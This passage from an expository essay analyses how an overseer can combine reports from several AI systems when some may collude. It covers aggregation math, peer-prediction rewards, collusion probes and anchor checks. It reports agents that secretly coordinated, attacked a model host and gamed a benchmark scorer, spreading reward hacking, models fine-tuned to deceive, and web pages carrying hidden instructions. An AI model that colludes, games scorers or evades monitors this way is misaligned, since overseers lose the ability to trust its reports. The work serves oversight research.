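| Two colluders' reports | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | **4.76** | **4.00** |

The first explanation is the true one. Under it, the honest sources' answers take slightly fewer bits to encode, because those sources tend to agree. All three give the same answer on 52% of items, so each of the two unanimous patterns has a probability of 0.26 and takes 1.94 bits. Each of the six split patterns has a probability of 0.08 and takes 3.64 bits. The average is 2.76 bits per item, compared with 3 bits for three independent coin flips.

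But the model assumes that errors are independent, so the first explanation has to treat the colluders' perfect agreement as a coincidence, and each colluder's report lowers the log-likelihood by a full bit. Under the second explanation, the hidden answer lowers it by one bit, and the two colluders' reports lower it no further because they always match that answer. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the second explanation, which wrongly treats the colluders as truthful. Over 200 items the difference grows to about 152 bits, so the false explanation makes the reports about 2¹⁵² times as probable as the true one does.

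An overseer who followed this result would be right half the time. A majority vote of all five sources would be right on 75.2% of items, and a majority vote of the three honest ones on 89.6%. The hard version of EM would do better than the best fit here. It would start from the majority's answers and estimate reliabilities of 76% for the honest sources and 74% for the colluders. These are too similar to change any answer, so it would stop at 75.2%.

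More honest sources help, but slowly. Against two colluders, it takes seven honest sources before the explanation that trusts them uses fewer bits than the one that trusts the colluders. Each extra colluder who repeats the coin flip adds another bit to the true explanation and none to the false one.

A method that allows for dependence might count two sources that never disagree as one. The true explanation would then take fewer bits than the false one, at 3.76. But if the method also allows the three honest sources to have a common teacher, it can explain their agreement without assuming they are right, and both explanations take 3.76 bits.

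### Two colluders who are usually truthful

When colluders flip coins, an overseer who checks a few of their answers can at least see that they are useless. In the second example, the colluders know the truth and report it on 95% of the items, but they all tell the same lie on the other 5%.

Suppose the overseer knows every source's exact accuracy. Each colluder is right 95% of the time and gets a weight of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, so the pair has 5.89. Each honest source is right 80% of the time and gets log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the three have 4.16. The colluders therefore outvote the honest sources on every item they lie about, even when all three honest sources are right. Weights estimated without labels would favor the colluders even more, because the colluders never disagree with each other and the three-source formula therefore puts their accuracy at 100%.

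| Rule | All items | Items the colluders lie about |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote with true accuracies | 95.0% | 0% |
| Majority of all five | 96.8% | 51.2% |
| Majority of the three honest sources | 89.6% | 89.6% |

The weighted vote, which is the best rule for independent sources, does worse here than a simple majority vote. Whether the overseer should want the colluders on the panel depends on what they lie about. If all errors are equally harmful, she does better with them than with the honest sources alone. If they lie only about the few functions that expose customers' data, she would be much safer without them.

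This tactic gives the colluders only limited control, because if they lied about more than one item in nine, their combined weight would fall below that of three unanimous honest sources. A bigger honest group also limits them. With eleven honest sources, the honest side would win on 84% of the items the colluders lie about.

### How many bad sources a panel can tolerate

Computer scientists have studied a related problem called *Byzantine agreement*, in which generals must agree on a plan by messenger even though some of them are traitors. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in 1982 that the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal, so tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals.

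In the case of three generals, a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then compare notes. One lieutenant receives "attack" from the commander, but the other tells him the order was "retreat". He can't tell whether the commander sent two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying. If the generals can sign their messages in a way that nobody can forge, he can tell which happened.

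An overseer who collects every report herself doesn't have this problem. If honest sources never made mistakes, she would need only a bare majority of honest sources, or 2f + 1 sources in all. The panels in both examples meet that condition, with three honest sources and two colluders. They still fail because the honest sources make mistakes and split their votes, while the colluders vote together. The Byzantine results also cover only whether the loyal generals agree on a plan, not whether the plan is good.

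When most of the sources are dishonest, the reports alone can't show which sources are honest. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) explains that a dishonest group could copy the honest raters' pattern of ratings but apply it to different items. Nothing in the table of ratings would then distinguish the two groups.

They prove that a small amount of trusted judgement is enough to break this tie. In their model, many raters score many items, and the overseer wants to find the best items, which make up a fraction β of the total. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, meaning they make independent errors and rank the items roughly as the overseer would. The others may do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave.

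The reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they form a large cluster. If they make up a fraction α of all raters, there can be at most 1/α separate clusters of that size. For example, if a fifth of the raters are reliable, the overseer has at most five candidate clusters, and she can compare each with her own ratings of some randomly chosen items.

Two raters may have no items in common, so the algorithm cannot always compare them directly. It first estimates which items each rater would put at the top, under a constraint that favours only a few distinct patterns among the raters. It then checks these lists against the overseer's ratings and averages the ones that match best.

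Let ε be how far the average quality of the chosen items may fall below that of the best ones. The result holds with 99% probability if the numbers of ratings are at least proportional to

1/(βα³ε⁴) for each rater, and log(1/(αβε))/(βε²) for the overseer.

When there are as many items as raters, neither the work each rater must do nor the work the overseer must do grows with the number of raters. Halving the fraction of raters who are reliable multiplies each rater's work by eight but hardly affects the overseer's.

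This result is about very large crowds. With α = 0.5 and β = ε = 0.1, the first expression is 800,000, and the second is about 1,000 before multiplying by its logarithm. Both also have unknown constant factors. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number for raters is probably higher than necessary, while the overseer's is close to the minimum. For a panel of five AI systems and 200 functions, the useful part is the idea of using outside judgement to choose between clusters.

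Even that would not remove the colluders in the second example. The guarantee covers average quality, so with ε = 0.05, as many as one in twenty of the chosen items could be worthless. An overseer who checked random items would also correctly find that the colluders were right more often than anyone else.

All these limits assume that the overseer knows how many separate parties are reporting. On an open website, one person can register under many names, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. Submitting false reports to shift the combined result is a form of *data poisoning*. Steinhardt and colleagues mention firms that have a motive to post good reviews of their own products and bad reviews of their rivals' products, and students who might collude to raise one another's marks.

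Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) point out in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that developers can copy an agent or alter it slightly at almost no cost, so an agent with a bad record can return under a new identity. An overseer who picks her own panel is less exposed to this than a public website is, but she still has to find out whether several of her chosen products run on the same model.

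### Evidence that AI agents coordinate

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests hacking skills, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from two independent AI safety organisations, reports that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Some put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to get information for the others.

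So current agents can coordinate on a large scale without anyone asking them to. It is harder to judge how readily an honest agent would join in. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those agents were also all trying to get a passing score on their tasks. Three systems from different companies reviewing the firm's program may have no such shared goal.

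Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested coordination under controlled conditions in *COLOSSEUM*. They put 19 models to work in teams with a common goal, on tasks such as scheduling meetings or transferring hospital patients. In some runs they gave two agents a private channel and no further instructions. In others they also told the pair to maximise its own joint reward.

They measured collusion in two ways. The first was the pair's advantage, which compares how much reward the pair missed with how much the other agents missed. The second was a score from 0 to 5 that another model gave for how collusive the messages looked. The table counts the models for which each measure rose, compared with runs without a private channel:

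| | Pair's advantage rose | Message score rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Private channel and instruction | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude unprompted. The counts in the first row only weakly support this. If the channel made no difference and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, the advantage would rise for 11 or more of the 19 models about a third of the time. The channel also gave the pair more chance to communicate, which could help them even if they did not want to harm the team. In one of the unprompted messages, an agent only suggests dividing up the tasks to avoid duplication.

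The agents' messages often didn't match their actions. In their messages, some agents planned to collude but then didn't, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". An overseer who read only the messages would overestimate the harm in these cases and miss it in others where the pair gained an advantage without saying anything suspicious.

In another of their experiments, several agents repeated the same false claim about a colleague, for example that it was away all week. The rest of the team believed the claim roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it. So when agents read one another's reports, colluders may sway the others' answers before the overseer sees them.

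Agents can also cheat together without agreeing to. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. With one OpenAI model, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw the cheats still cheated.

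Agents sometimes cheated without any contact with each other. Of 68 agents that worked alone, 30 cheated after reading an added sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. An overseer who gives every source the same badly worded instructions could therefore get the same dishonest answer from all of them.

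Models differed greatly in Vaid's experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one test, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheater, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two warnings. All the experiments used programming tasks with a single faulty test, and the agents copied a visible method rather than coordinating secretly. Copying still affects the reports an overseer receives much as coordination would, because the errors are no longer independent.

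### Detecting the decision to collude

If an overseer can't detect collusion from the reports, they might look inside the models. Researchers have trained probes on models' internal activity to tell colluding agents from honest ones. Some of these probes appeared almost perfect, with an AUROC close to 1, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen colluder gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest agent.

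In these tests, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) checked for this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. One published probe couldn't distinguish these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Their reconstruction of another detector flagged 85% of the refusers and 88% of the colluders.

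Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe that did separate the two groups, with an AUROC of 1.00. The AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the model's input. Timing inflated earlier results as well. A rule based only on the agents' votes scored 0.990 after the vote, when the harm had already occurred, but detected nothing before the vote.

Reading the public discussion was little help in detecting collusion. In 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the group's preferred option before the vote. The best text-based monitor in the study caught 5% of attempts when allowed one false alarm per hundred honest discussions.

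The decision to collude does leave some trace in a model's internal activity, however. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions, let each choose whether to join, and trained a probe on those choices. The probe reached 0.73 with the instruction removed, and caught 45% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate. Probes also identified agents that had acquired the collusive goal through training, with an AUROC of 0.995, though they may have been detecting some other effect of that training. Probes require access to the models' internal activity, which a firm that rents three commercial systems usually doesn't have.

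### Would more advanced systems collude?

The evidence from current agents does not settle what more capable systems would do. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) expects them to coordinate against their overseers. He imagines 20 superintelligent systems with different goals, plus humanity, and argues that the 20 would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out.

The argument holds even if the systems have different goals and don't like each other, as long as they gain more from a deal than from a fight and can trust each other to keep it. Yudkowsky thinks such systems could establish that trust by reasoning about one another's code. People can't do that reliably, so they could not join the deal. An overseer who uses one such system to check another would then get the answer that suits both systems.

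Eric Drexler holds that collusion is much easier to prevent. He made the case in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, has defended it in exchanges since Yudkowsky's essay appeared, and restates it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). In one of those exchanges, Drexler calls collusion "fragile under conditions that are quite natural to implement". He lists these conditions alongside their opposites:

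| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector can spoil it |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposing goals |
| Free communication | Few, controlled channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions, mostly hidden from others |
| Everyone knows the situation | Systems lack shared knowledge of the situation |

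Drexler argues that developers already have practical reasons to choose the right-hand column. For example, they get better answers when several different systems propose solutions and others look for faults. He also says dismissing the approach would take "something like a theorem", since he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion.

They disagree mainly about whether an overseer can control what the systems know about each other. If each system can work out from general knowledge what the others are like and what they would agree to, blocking communication between them does little to prevent collusion. If it can't, a system that tries to collude risks exposure every time it lies, because it doesn't know which checker will report it.

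The events of July 2026 support parts of both positions. The agents had similar aims, could communicate freely once they found the message board, and didn't need everyone to take part, all of which Drexler's list would predict. But OpenAI had meant to isolate them and failed. Their large number did not prevent collusion either, since one agent's refusal didn't stop the rest. None of these agents was close to the kind of system Yudkowsky has in mind, so the incident can't show whether Drexler's precautions would still work on one. It does show that an overseer should test whether her precautions are in place.

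### Making collusion harder

A typical truth discovery panel has several of the features in the left-hand column. It has few systems, often with similar training, and in both worked examples two colluders out of five were enough. An overseer can change some of this with little effort by collecting the reports separately, so that no system sees another's answer, and by starting a new session for each item, so that no system can build on what happened before.

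Idowu and colleagues draw a parallel with auctions. In an open auction, cartel members can watch each other's bids and punish anyone who breaks the agreement. With sealed bids, a member can undercut the others and win before they notice. Hiding the reports doesn't always prevent coordination, though. They also cite simulations in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without exchanging any messages, because each could observe what the others charged.

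The overseer can also make collusion vulnerable to a single defector by not letting a majority settle disputed items. Suppose that in the second example she sends every item on which the five sources disagree to a human expert. The lie then gets through only if all three honest sources make the same mistake, which has a probability of 0.8%. But honest mistakes also trigger reviews, so the expert would have to check about 103 of the 200 functions. If the honest sources were right 98% of the time, that number would fall to about 21.

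A dissenting source is useful only if somebody acts on what it reports. The technology site tbreak describes a September 2026 experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical problems and one found a way to make the automatic grader accept fake proofs. About 24% of the agents checked the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they couldn't stop the cheating because they had no means of enforcement. Nakamura and colleagues found that an overseer could significantly reduce collusion by auditing the private channel and by checking agents' claims against shared records.

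Competition authorities go further and reward cartel members that report the others. When the European Commission fined a cartel of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016, it spared MAN a fine of about €1.2 billion because MAN had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest immunity from penalties for the first AI agent that reports a collusive plan, and smaller benefits for those that report later. They also propose dedicated whistleblower agents, which developers would reward for exposing the others.

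Such incentives are mostly untested on language models. In one cited simulation, a penalty for pricing above the market average reduced collusion between simple pricing programs to near zero. With more general systems, it is harder to decide whom to penalise, since investigators may be unable to trace a coordinated outcome to any one agent, and a developer can replace a penalised agent with a slightly altered copy. Heavy penalties might also discourage useful cooperation. The overseer needs a rule that rewards honest reports but not coordinated lies. Rewarding agreement alone would favour colluders, since they always agree.

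## Scoring a report by how well it predicts the others

The methods so far take the reports as given and estimate which sources to trust. An overseer who can reward the sources can also choose a reward that they maximize by reporting honestly. For people, the reward might be money or a good rating. For an AI system, it is usually a training score, which makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. An overseer who only rents three finished systems can still calculate such scores, but they won't change how those systems behave.

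*Peer prediction* is a family of rewards that need no answer key. Each rewards a report according to how much it helps predict the reports of other sources.

### Why not just pay for agreement?

Rewarding sources for agreeing can encourage false reports even when nobody colludes. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows this with an example about product ratings. Half of the products are good and half are poor. Customers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of poor ones. After a bad experience, a customer can work out that the next customer still has a 54% chance of a good one. If the only reward is for matching the next report, the first customer should report "good".

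Their remedy is to turn each report into a prediction and score the prediction. A report of "bad" becomes a forecast that another customer will report "good" with probability 54%, and a report of "good" becomes a forecast of 71%. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the other customer actually reported. After a bad experience, the choice looks like this:

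| Report | Score if the other reports "good" | Score if the other reports "bad" | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" (honest) | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| "Good" (false) | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

Honest reporting works best because the logarithmic score is *proper*, meaning that forecasters score highest on average when they state the probabilities they believe. The organiser does the calculation, so the customer only has to report what happened. The organiser can add a constant to every score or multiply them all by a positive number without changing the best report, and can therefore compensate customers for the effort of checking carefully.

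The organiser does need to know beforehand how common good products are and how often each kind pleases a customer. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, avoids this by asking each respondent for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. The answer then earns

log(share of respondents who gave it ÷ share that respondents predicted)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The surprisingly popular rule makes a similar comparison to choose an answer, whereas here it determines a reward. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

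Suppose a large group of honest customers rates a poor product. "Bad" gets 55% of the reports, but the geometric mean of the predictions for it is only 37.5%, so it earns log(55/37.5) = 0.38. "Good" gets 45% against a prediction of 60.9% and earns −0.30. The same calculation for a good product gives the first row of this table:

| | "Good" earns | "Bad" earns |
|---|---|---|
| Product is good | 0.22 | −0.73 |
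| Product is poor | −0.30 | 0.38 |
| Expected after a bad experience | −0.19 | 0.15 |

The last row uses the 79% probability that a product is poor, given one bad experience. The honest report again scores highest. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) points out that the original proof assumes a very large number of respondents, which an overseer with three systems doesn't have.

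### Truth is only one equilibrium

These calculations assume that everyone else is honest, so they show that honesty is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing their own strategy alone. There can be other equilibria. If every customer reports "good" whatever happened, each scores −0.34, and anyone who switches to "bad" scores −0.62, so nobody has a reason to switch. Everyone also does better than under honesty, which scores −0.63 on average. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that honesty is typically not the highest-scoring equilibrium in the original method.

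A better scoring rule can remove this temptation. That paper gives one for symmetric questions with two possible observations, and *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) designs a market in which uninformative reports earn nothing.

Relabelling, in which every source swaps "good" and "bad", is harder to deal with because it leaves the reports as informative as before, much like the mirror solution in reliability estimates. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, without the underlying probabilities, no non-trivial mechanism can guarantee that honesty scores strictly higher than a relabelling. They construct a mechanism in which honesty scores as high as any relabelling and strictly higher than any other equilibrium where all the sources use the same strategy.

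They call relabelling unnatural and risky because it takes extreme coordination. That seems right for strangers rating restaurants, but copies of one AI model might manage it more easily, since they would tend to choose the same strategy without discussing it.

Even when honesty is an equilibrium, training may not lead to it. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum to train a model not to give in to users who state a wrong opinion. The "respondents" were several answers from the same model to the same question. Under pressure from a user, the share of answers that flipped fell from 23% to 4% and accuracy rose from 80% to 93%, without any labels. But only two of the four peer-prediction rewards they compared reduced sycophancy, although honesty is an equilibrium under all four. Those two reward an answer more as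 it becomes rarer, and Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that this matters more than the equilibrium does.

Their reward is also aimed at what the model believes, so it won't correct a sincere mistake.

### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to long written answers from several models. Each comparison has three roles. The *source* is the model whose answer gets the score, the *target* is another model that answered the same question, and the *expert* is a third model that tries to predict the target's answer. The source earns

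log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The expert gives both probabilities, first with the source's answer and then without it. If the answer raises the probability from 50% to 80%, the source scores log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If the answer misleads the expert and lowers the probability from 50% to 20%, the source scores −0.92. Every participant serves as both source and target, and the final score is an average over all targets and experts.

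In practice, the expert is a language model prompted with three earlier questions and the answers "Alice" and "Bob" gave, followed by a new question and Alice's answer. The program calculates the probability the expert assigns to the exact text of Bob's answer to the new question. The answers include the reasoning, which makes up most of the text and therefore most of the score.

Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, while someone who makes one of those mistakes may have no idea what the right answer looks like. A well-informed source can therefore help the expert predict a badly informed target, but not the other way round, so this method doesn't simply reward similarity.

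The first of two theorems assumes that all participants and experts share a *prior*, the same beliefs about how the participants' private answers are distributed and related. Honesty by everyone is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. If everyone is honest, a source's expected score for one target is the *mutual information* between the source's answer and the target's, which measures how much knowing one answer reduces uncertainty about the other. Distorting an answer can't increase that information, but a one-to-one relabelling leaves it unchanged, so a dishonest equilibrium can tie with the honest one. For example, a system that always reports the opposite of what it finds on yes-or-no questions would score as well as an honest one if the expert knew it did this.

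The second theorem drops the shared prior. The participants' and experts' priors can differ, but they must all come from the same population and vary within limits. Let I bound how strongly any two answers can be associated, and let L bound how far two priors can disagree about the probability of an answer, measured as a log ratio. With K possible answers, if the numbers of participants and of experts are each at least

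(16(I + L)/ε) × log((I + L)/ε + K/δ)

then with probability 1 − δ nobody can gain more than ε by deceiving alone.

For I + L = 2, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, the theorem's guarantee requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to 1,023 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller panels may still work, though experiments would have to show that.

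### A small expert and a larger liar

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the scores could undo training in deception. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of which was told to deceive, and scored them with a single expert with only 135 million parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subject areas, and the scoring did not use their answer keys. Finally, they trained the deceptive model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

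The model recovered most of its lost accuracy. It did better than with ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge model, which read each answer and scored it. The expert was about 60 times smaller than the model it helped to train. However, three of the four participants had no instruction to deceive, so most answers were honest.

In further tests, the same model answered each question both honestly and deceptively, and the researchers measured how well the scores distinguished the two kinds of answer. Peer prediction distinguished them better as the participants grew larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Judge models did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

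The paper explains why a weaker expert would be better by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, so the informant's testimony makes little difference. A weak juror has to rely on the testimony, so honest testimony helps a great deal and false testimony does more damage, which widens the gap between their scores.

The researchers also considered whether the method only rewards resemblance to the majority, which would favor honest answers if they resemble one another. They repeated the tests with models from different families and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants, and saw similar trends. The trend also appeared with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to deceive.

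This result does not hold for every pair of models. When the participants were honest and deceptive versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest answer scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, but on only 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert and 74% with a 7-billion-parameter expert from the same family.

### High scores for wrong answers

Distinguishing a deliberate lie from an honest answer is easier than distinguishing a right answer from a wrong one. For the second task, Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct. The participants were models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters.

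| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, answers with higher scores were slightly more likely to be wrong. An overseer with a 7-billion-parameter model would have done better to ask it to judge the answers directly.

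The paper calls the low values a statistical artefact of comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label. This can explain only a small part of the effect, because the correlation would still be 0.87 if scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, with every wrong answer in the lower half and every right one in the upper half. The artefact also doesn't explain the negative values.

Scores predict accuracy better when averaged over a whole subject. The correlation between a model's mean score in a subject and its accuracy there was 0.50 overall, but it was 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics, 0.75 in physics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Because of this variation, an overseer would need to know what kind of subject she was dealing with before relying on the scores. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models have more similar priors about scientific subjects. They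 also recommend choosing the expert by trying several on tasks with known answers.

### When deceivers are in the majority

Both theorems cover only a participant who deceives alone. Qiu and colleagues also tested groups with more deceivers, telling one, two or three of four Llama-3.1-8B participants to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but when two or three deceived, they scored better.

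Using an expert with 360 million parameters made the method more robust to deception. Honest participants still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The researchers also compared each participant's score for honesty with the score it would have received by switching to deception while the others kept their answers. Honesty scored higher on average in all three groups. Such a reward could therefore push models towards honesty even in a group where the deceptive participants currently have the higher scores.

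The deceivers in this experiment each wrote their own false answer, so the experiment doesn't test how the method handles a lie that several sources have agreed on. We can calculate the scores in that case for the earlier panel of three honest sources, each right 80% of the time, and two colluders who share a coin flip. Suppose the expert has learned how the five usually answer. One colluder's report raises the probability of the other's from 50% to 100%, which scores log 2 = 0.69, but it doesn't help the expert predict the honest sources' reports. Each colluder therefore scores an average of 0.17 over the four possible targets. An honest source scores 0.07 for each of the other two honest sources and nothing for the colluders, an average of 0.03.

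The colluders therefore earn about five times as much for worthless reports. This doesn't contradict the first theorem, which assumes that each report can depend only on the participant's own private answer, not on a shared coin.

### Scoring web pages claim by claim

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, apply peer prediction to search engines that summarise several web pages in one answer. The reward here is exposure, because a page that scores too low is left out of the summary. Their method, Truthful Text Summarization, works in four steps:

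1. To score a page, a language model summarises other pages and splits the summary into separate claims. The page can't influence the claims that it will be tested on.
2. A model reads whether each page supports each claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
3. The method compares the page's positions with those of every other page and averages the results.
4. It drops the pages that score below a threshold and writes a new summary from the rest.

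The score for two pages is the rate at which they agree about the same claim, minus the rate at which one page's position on a claim matches the other's position on a *different* claim. The subtraction removes agreement that comes from a general tendency to support or contradict claims, so two pages that contradict every claim score zero.

If a share q of the claims is true, the expected score is

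2q(1 − q) × c₁c₂ × v₁v₂

where c is the share of claims that a page takes a position on. The quantity v is its informativeness, the probability that it supports a true claim minus the probability that it supports a false one. When both pages cover every claim, this is half the covariance from which Parisi and colleagues estimate accuracy. If half the functions in the firm's program are open, A would earn 0.08 on average and B and C 0.05 each, which is the right order.

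Jiang and colleagues assume that claims are independent, that pages err independently given whether a claim is true, and that the other pages are informative on average. They also assume that inclusion is worth more to an author than the effort of checking facts. Under these assumptions, as the number of claims grows, honest reporting leaves an author at least as well off as any other strategy, and strictly better off than writing without checking.

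With a suitable threshold, reporting honestly also beats any strategy that changes at least a given share of the page's positions. The method needs more claims to deter smaller shares of misreporting, about four times as many each time the share is halved. The guarantee therefore offers little protection against a single important lie.

The main tests used two collections of search questions. For each question, a model wrote seven pages. Four were full and accurate, one was short but accurate, one gave a plausible false answer, and the last also contained hidden instructions to the summarising model.

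| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Keep only claims that most pages support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 72.3% | 77.1% |

These figures are the shares of summaries that gave the right answer. Five of the seven pages were accurate, so the assumption that peers are informative held easily.

A harder test included four pages that contradicted every claim and made up at least half of the pool. A scoring rule based on majorities scored these pages highest, and only 9.5% of the summaries were right. Truthful Text Summarization gave them scores of almost exactly zero and got 74.2% right. Jiang and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.06 to 0.01 for this test. The honest pages' scores averaged only about 0.03, so many of them would probably have fallen below the original threshold, and an overseer might not know to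 lower it.

The four pages were also an easy bloc to defeat because their positions carried no information. Suppose instead that four sources know the truth and always assert the opposite, while two honest sources are always right. If half the claims are true, each liar scores 0.1 and each honest source scores −0.3. The method would discard the honest sources and keep the liars, because the assumption that peers are informative on average no longer holds.

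The researchers tested the method on 43 questions with real web pages, adding hidden instructions to one of the pages. The method got 65.9% right, compared with 46.3% for a plain summary. It gave the page with the hidden instructions a clearly lower score, but the other deceptive page scored 0.047, barely less than the lowest-scoring accurate page at 0.049.

### Saying what the others will say

A source can earn a high score without telling the truth even if it doesn't collude with the others. Miller and colleagues discuss the "yes man", an employee who knows something about both a business plan and what the boss will think of it. If the boss's opinion decides the reward, the employee gains by slanting the report towards that opinion. The method Miller and colleagues propose has the same weakness whenever a source knows more about the other reports than its honest answer would reveal.

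AI systems that predict human verdicts create the same incentive. Suppose again that B and C predict a human reviewer's verdicts on the firm's program, while A reports its own findings. If A started predicting the reviewer as well as they do, its accuracy would fall from 90% to 77%, but its rewards would rise:

| Reward to A | Reports its findings | Predicts the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the same function minus agreement across functions | 0.22 | 0.41 |
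| Log score of Qiu and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.38 |

The figures assume that half the functions are open and the expert knows how often each pair of systems agrees. Training on either reward would push the one system that reports its findings towards copying the reviewer's mistakes.

Miller and colleagues suggest asking separately for each kind of information that a rater might have. The overseer could ask every system what it found, and then what a human reviewer would conclude. That removes a reason to mix findings with predictions of the reviewer's verdict, but B and C could still answer both questions with that verdict, and A would then score higher by doing the same.

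## What an overseer can add: known answers, logic and abstention

Systems that all predict the same reviewer's verdicts support one another's reports just as honest systems would. To detect their errors, the overseer needs something besides the reports. She can establish some true answers herself, look for logical conflicts, or refuse to accept an answer until enough systems support it.

### Checking some answers by hand

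An *anchor item* is one whose true answer the overseer knows or can establish. In the firm's program, a security engineer could find the answer for one function by trying to break in through it. This might take hours, so the overseer has time for only a few anchors.

Some problems can be resolved with very few anchors (questions with known answers). The mirror solution leaves open whether a source is right 90% or 10% of the time. Five random anchors are enough to tell, because a source that is right 90% of the time has a 99% chance of getting at least three of them right.

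About ten anchors are enough to choose between the two clusters in the earlier example, where A, D and E agreed closely, B and C agreed closely, and either cluster might have been repeating a reviewer's mistakes. The overseer should pick functions on which A and B disagree. A is right on 73% of those functions if B and C are repeating the mistakes, but on only 13% if A, D and E are. An overseer who checks ten of these functions and trusts A's cluster when A is right on at least five will choose correctly at least 97% of the time.

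Errors that every source shares occur on items where the sources agree, so the overseer needs to check a random sample of all items to find them. When A, B and C all predicted the reviewer's verdicts, the three-source formula estimated each system's accuracy at 95%, but it was actually 77%. If she checked 50 random functions, she would find 11 or 12 errors from each system instead of the two or three she expected from the estimate. The correct answers for this check have to come from the engineer's tests. If the reviewer supplied them, all three systems would score about 95%, which would seem to confirm the false estimate.

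### Catching a selective liar

Known answers can also expose a source that lies about only a few items. If it lies about a fraction x of all items, n random checks miss every lie with probability (1 − x)ⁿ.

| Share of items the source lies about | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a lie |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

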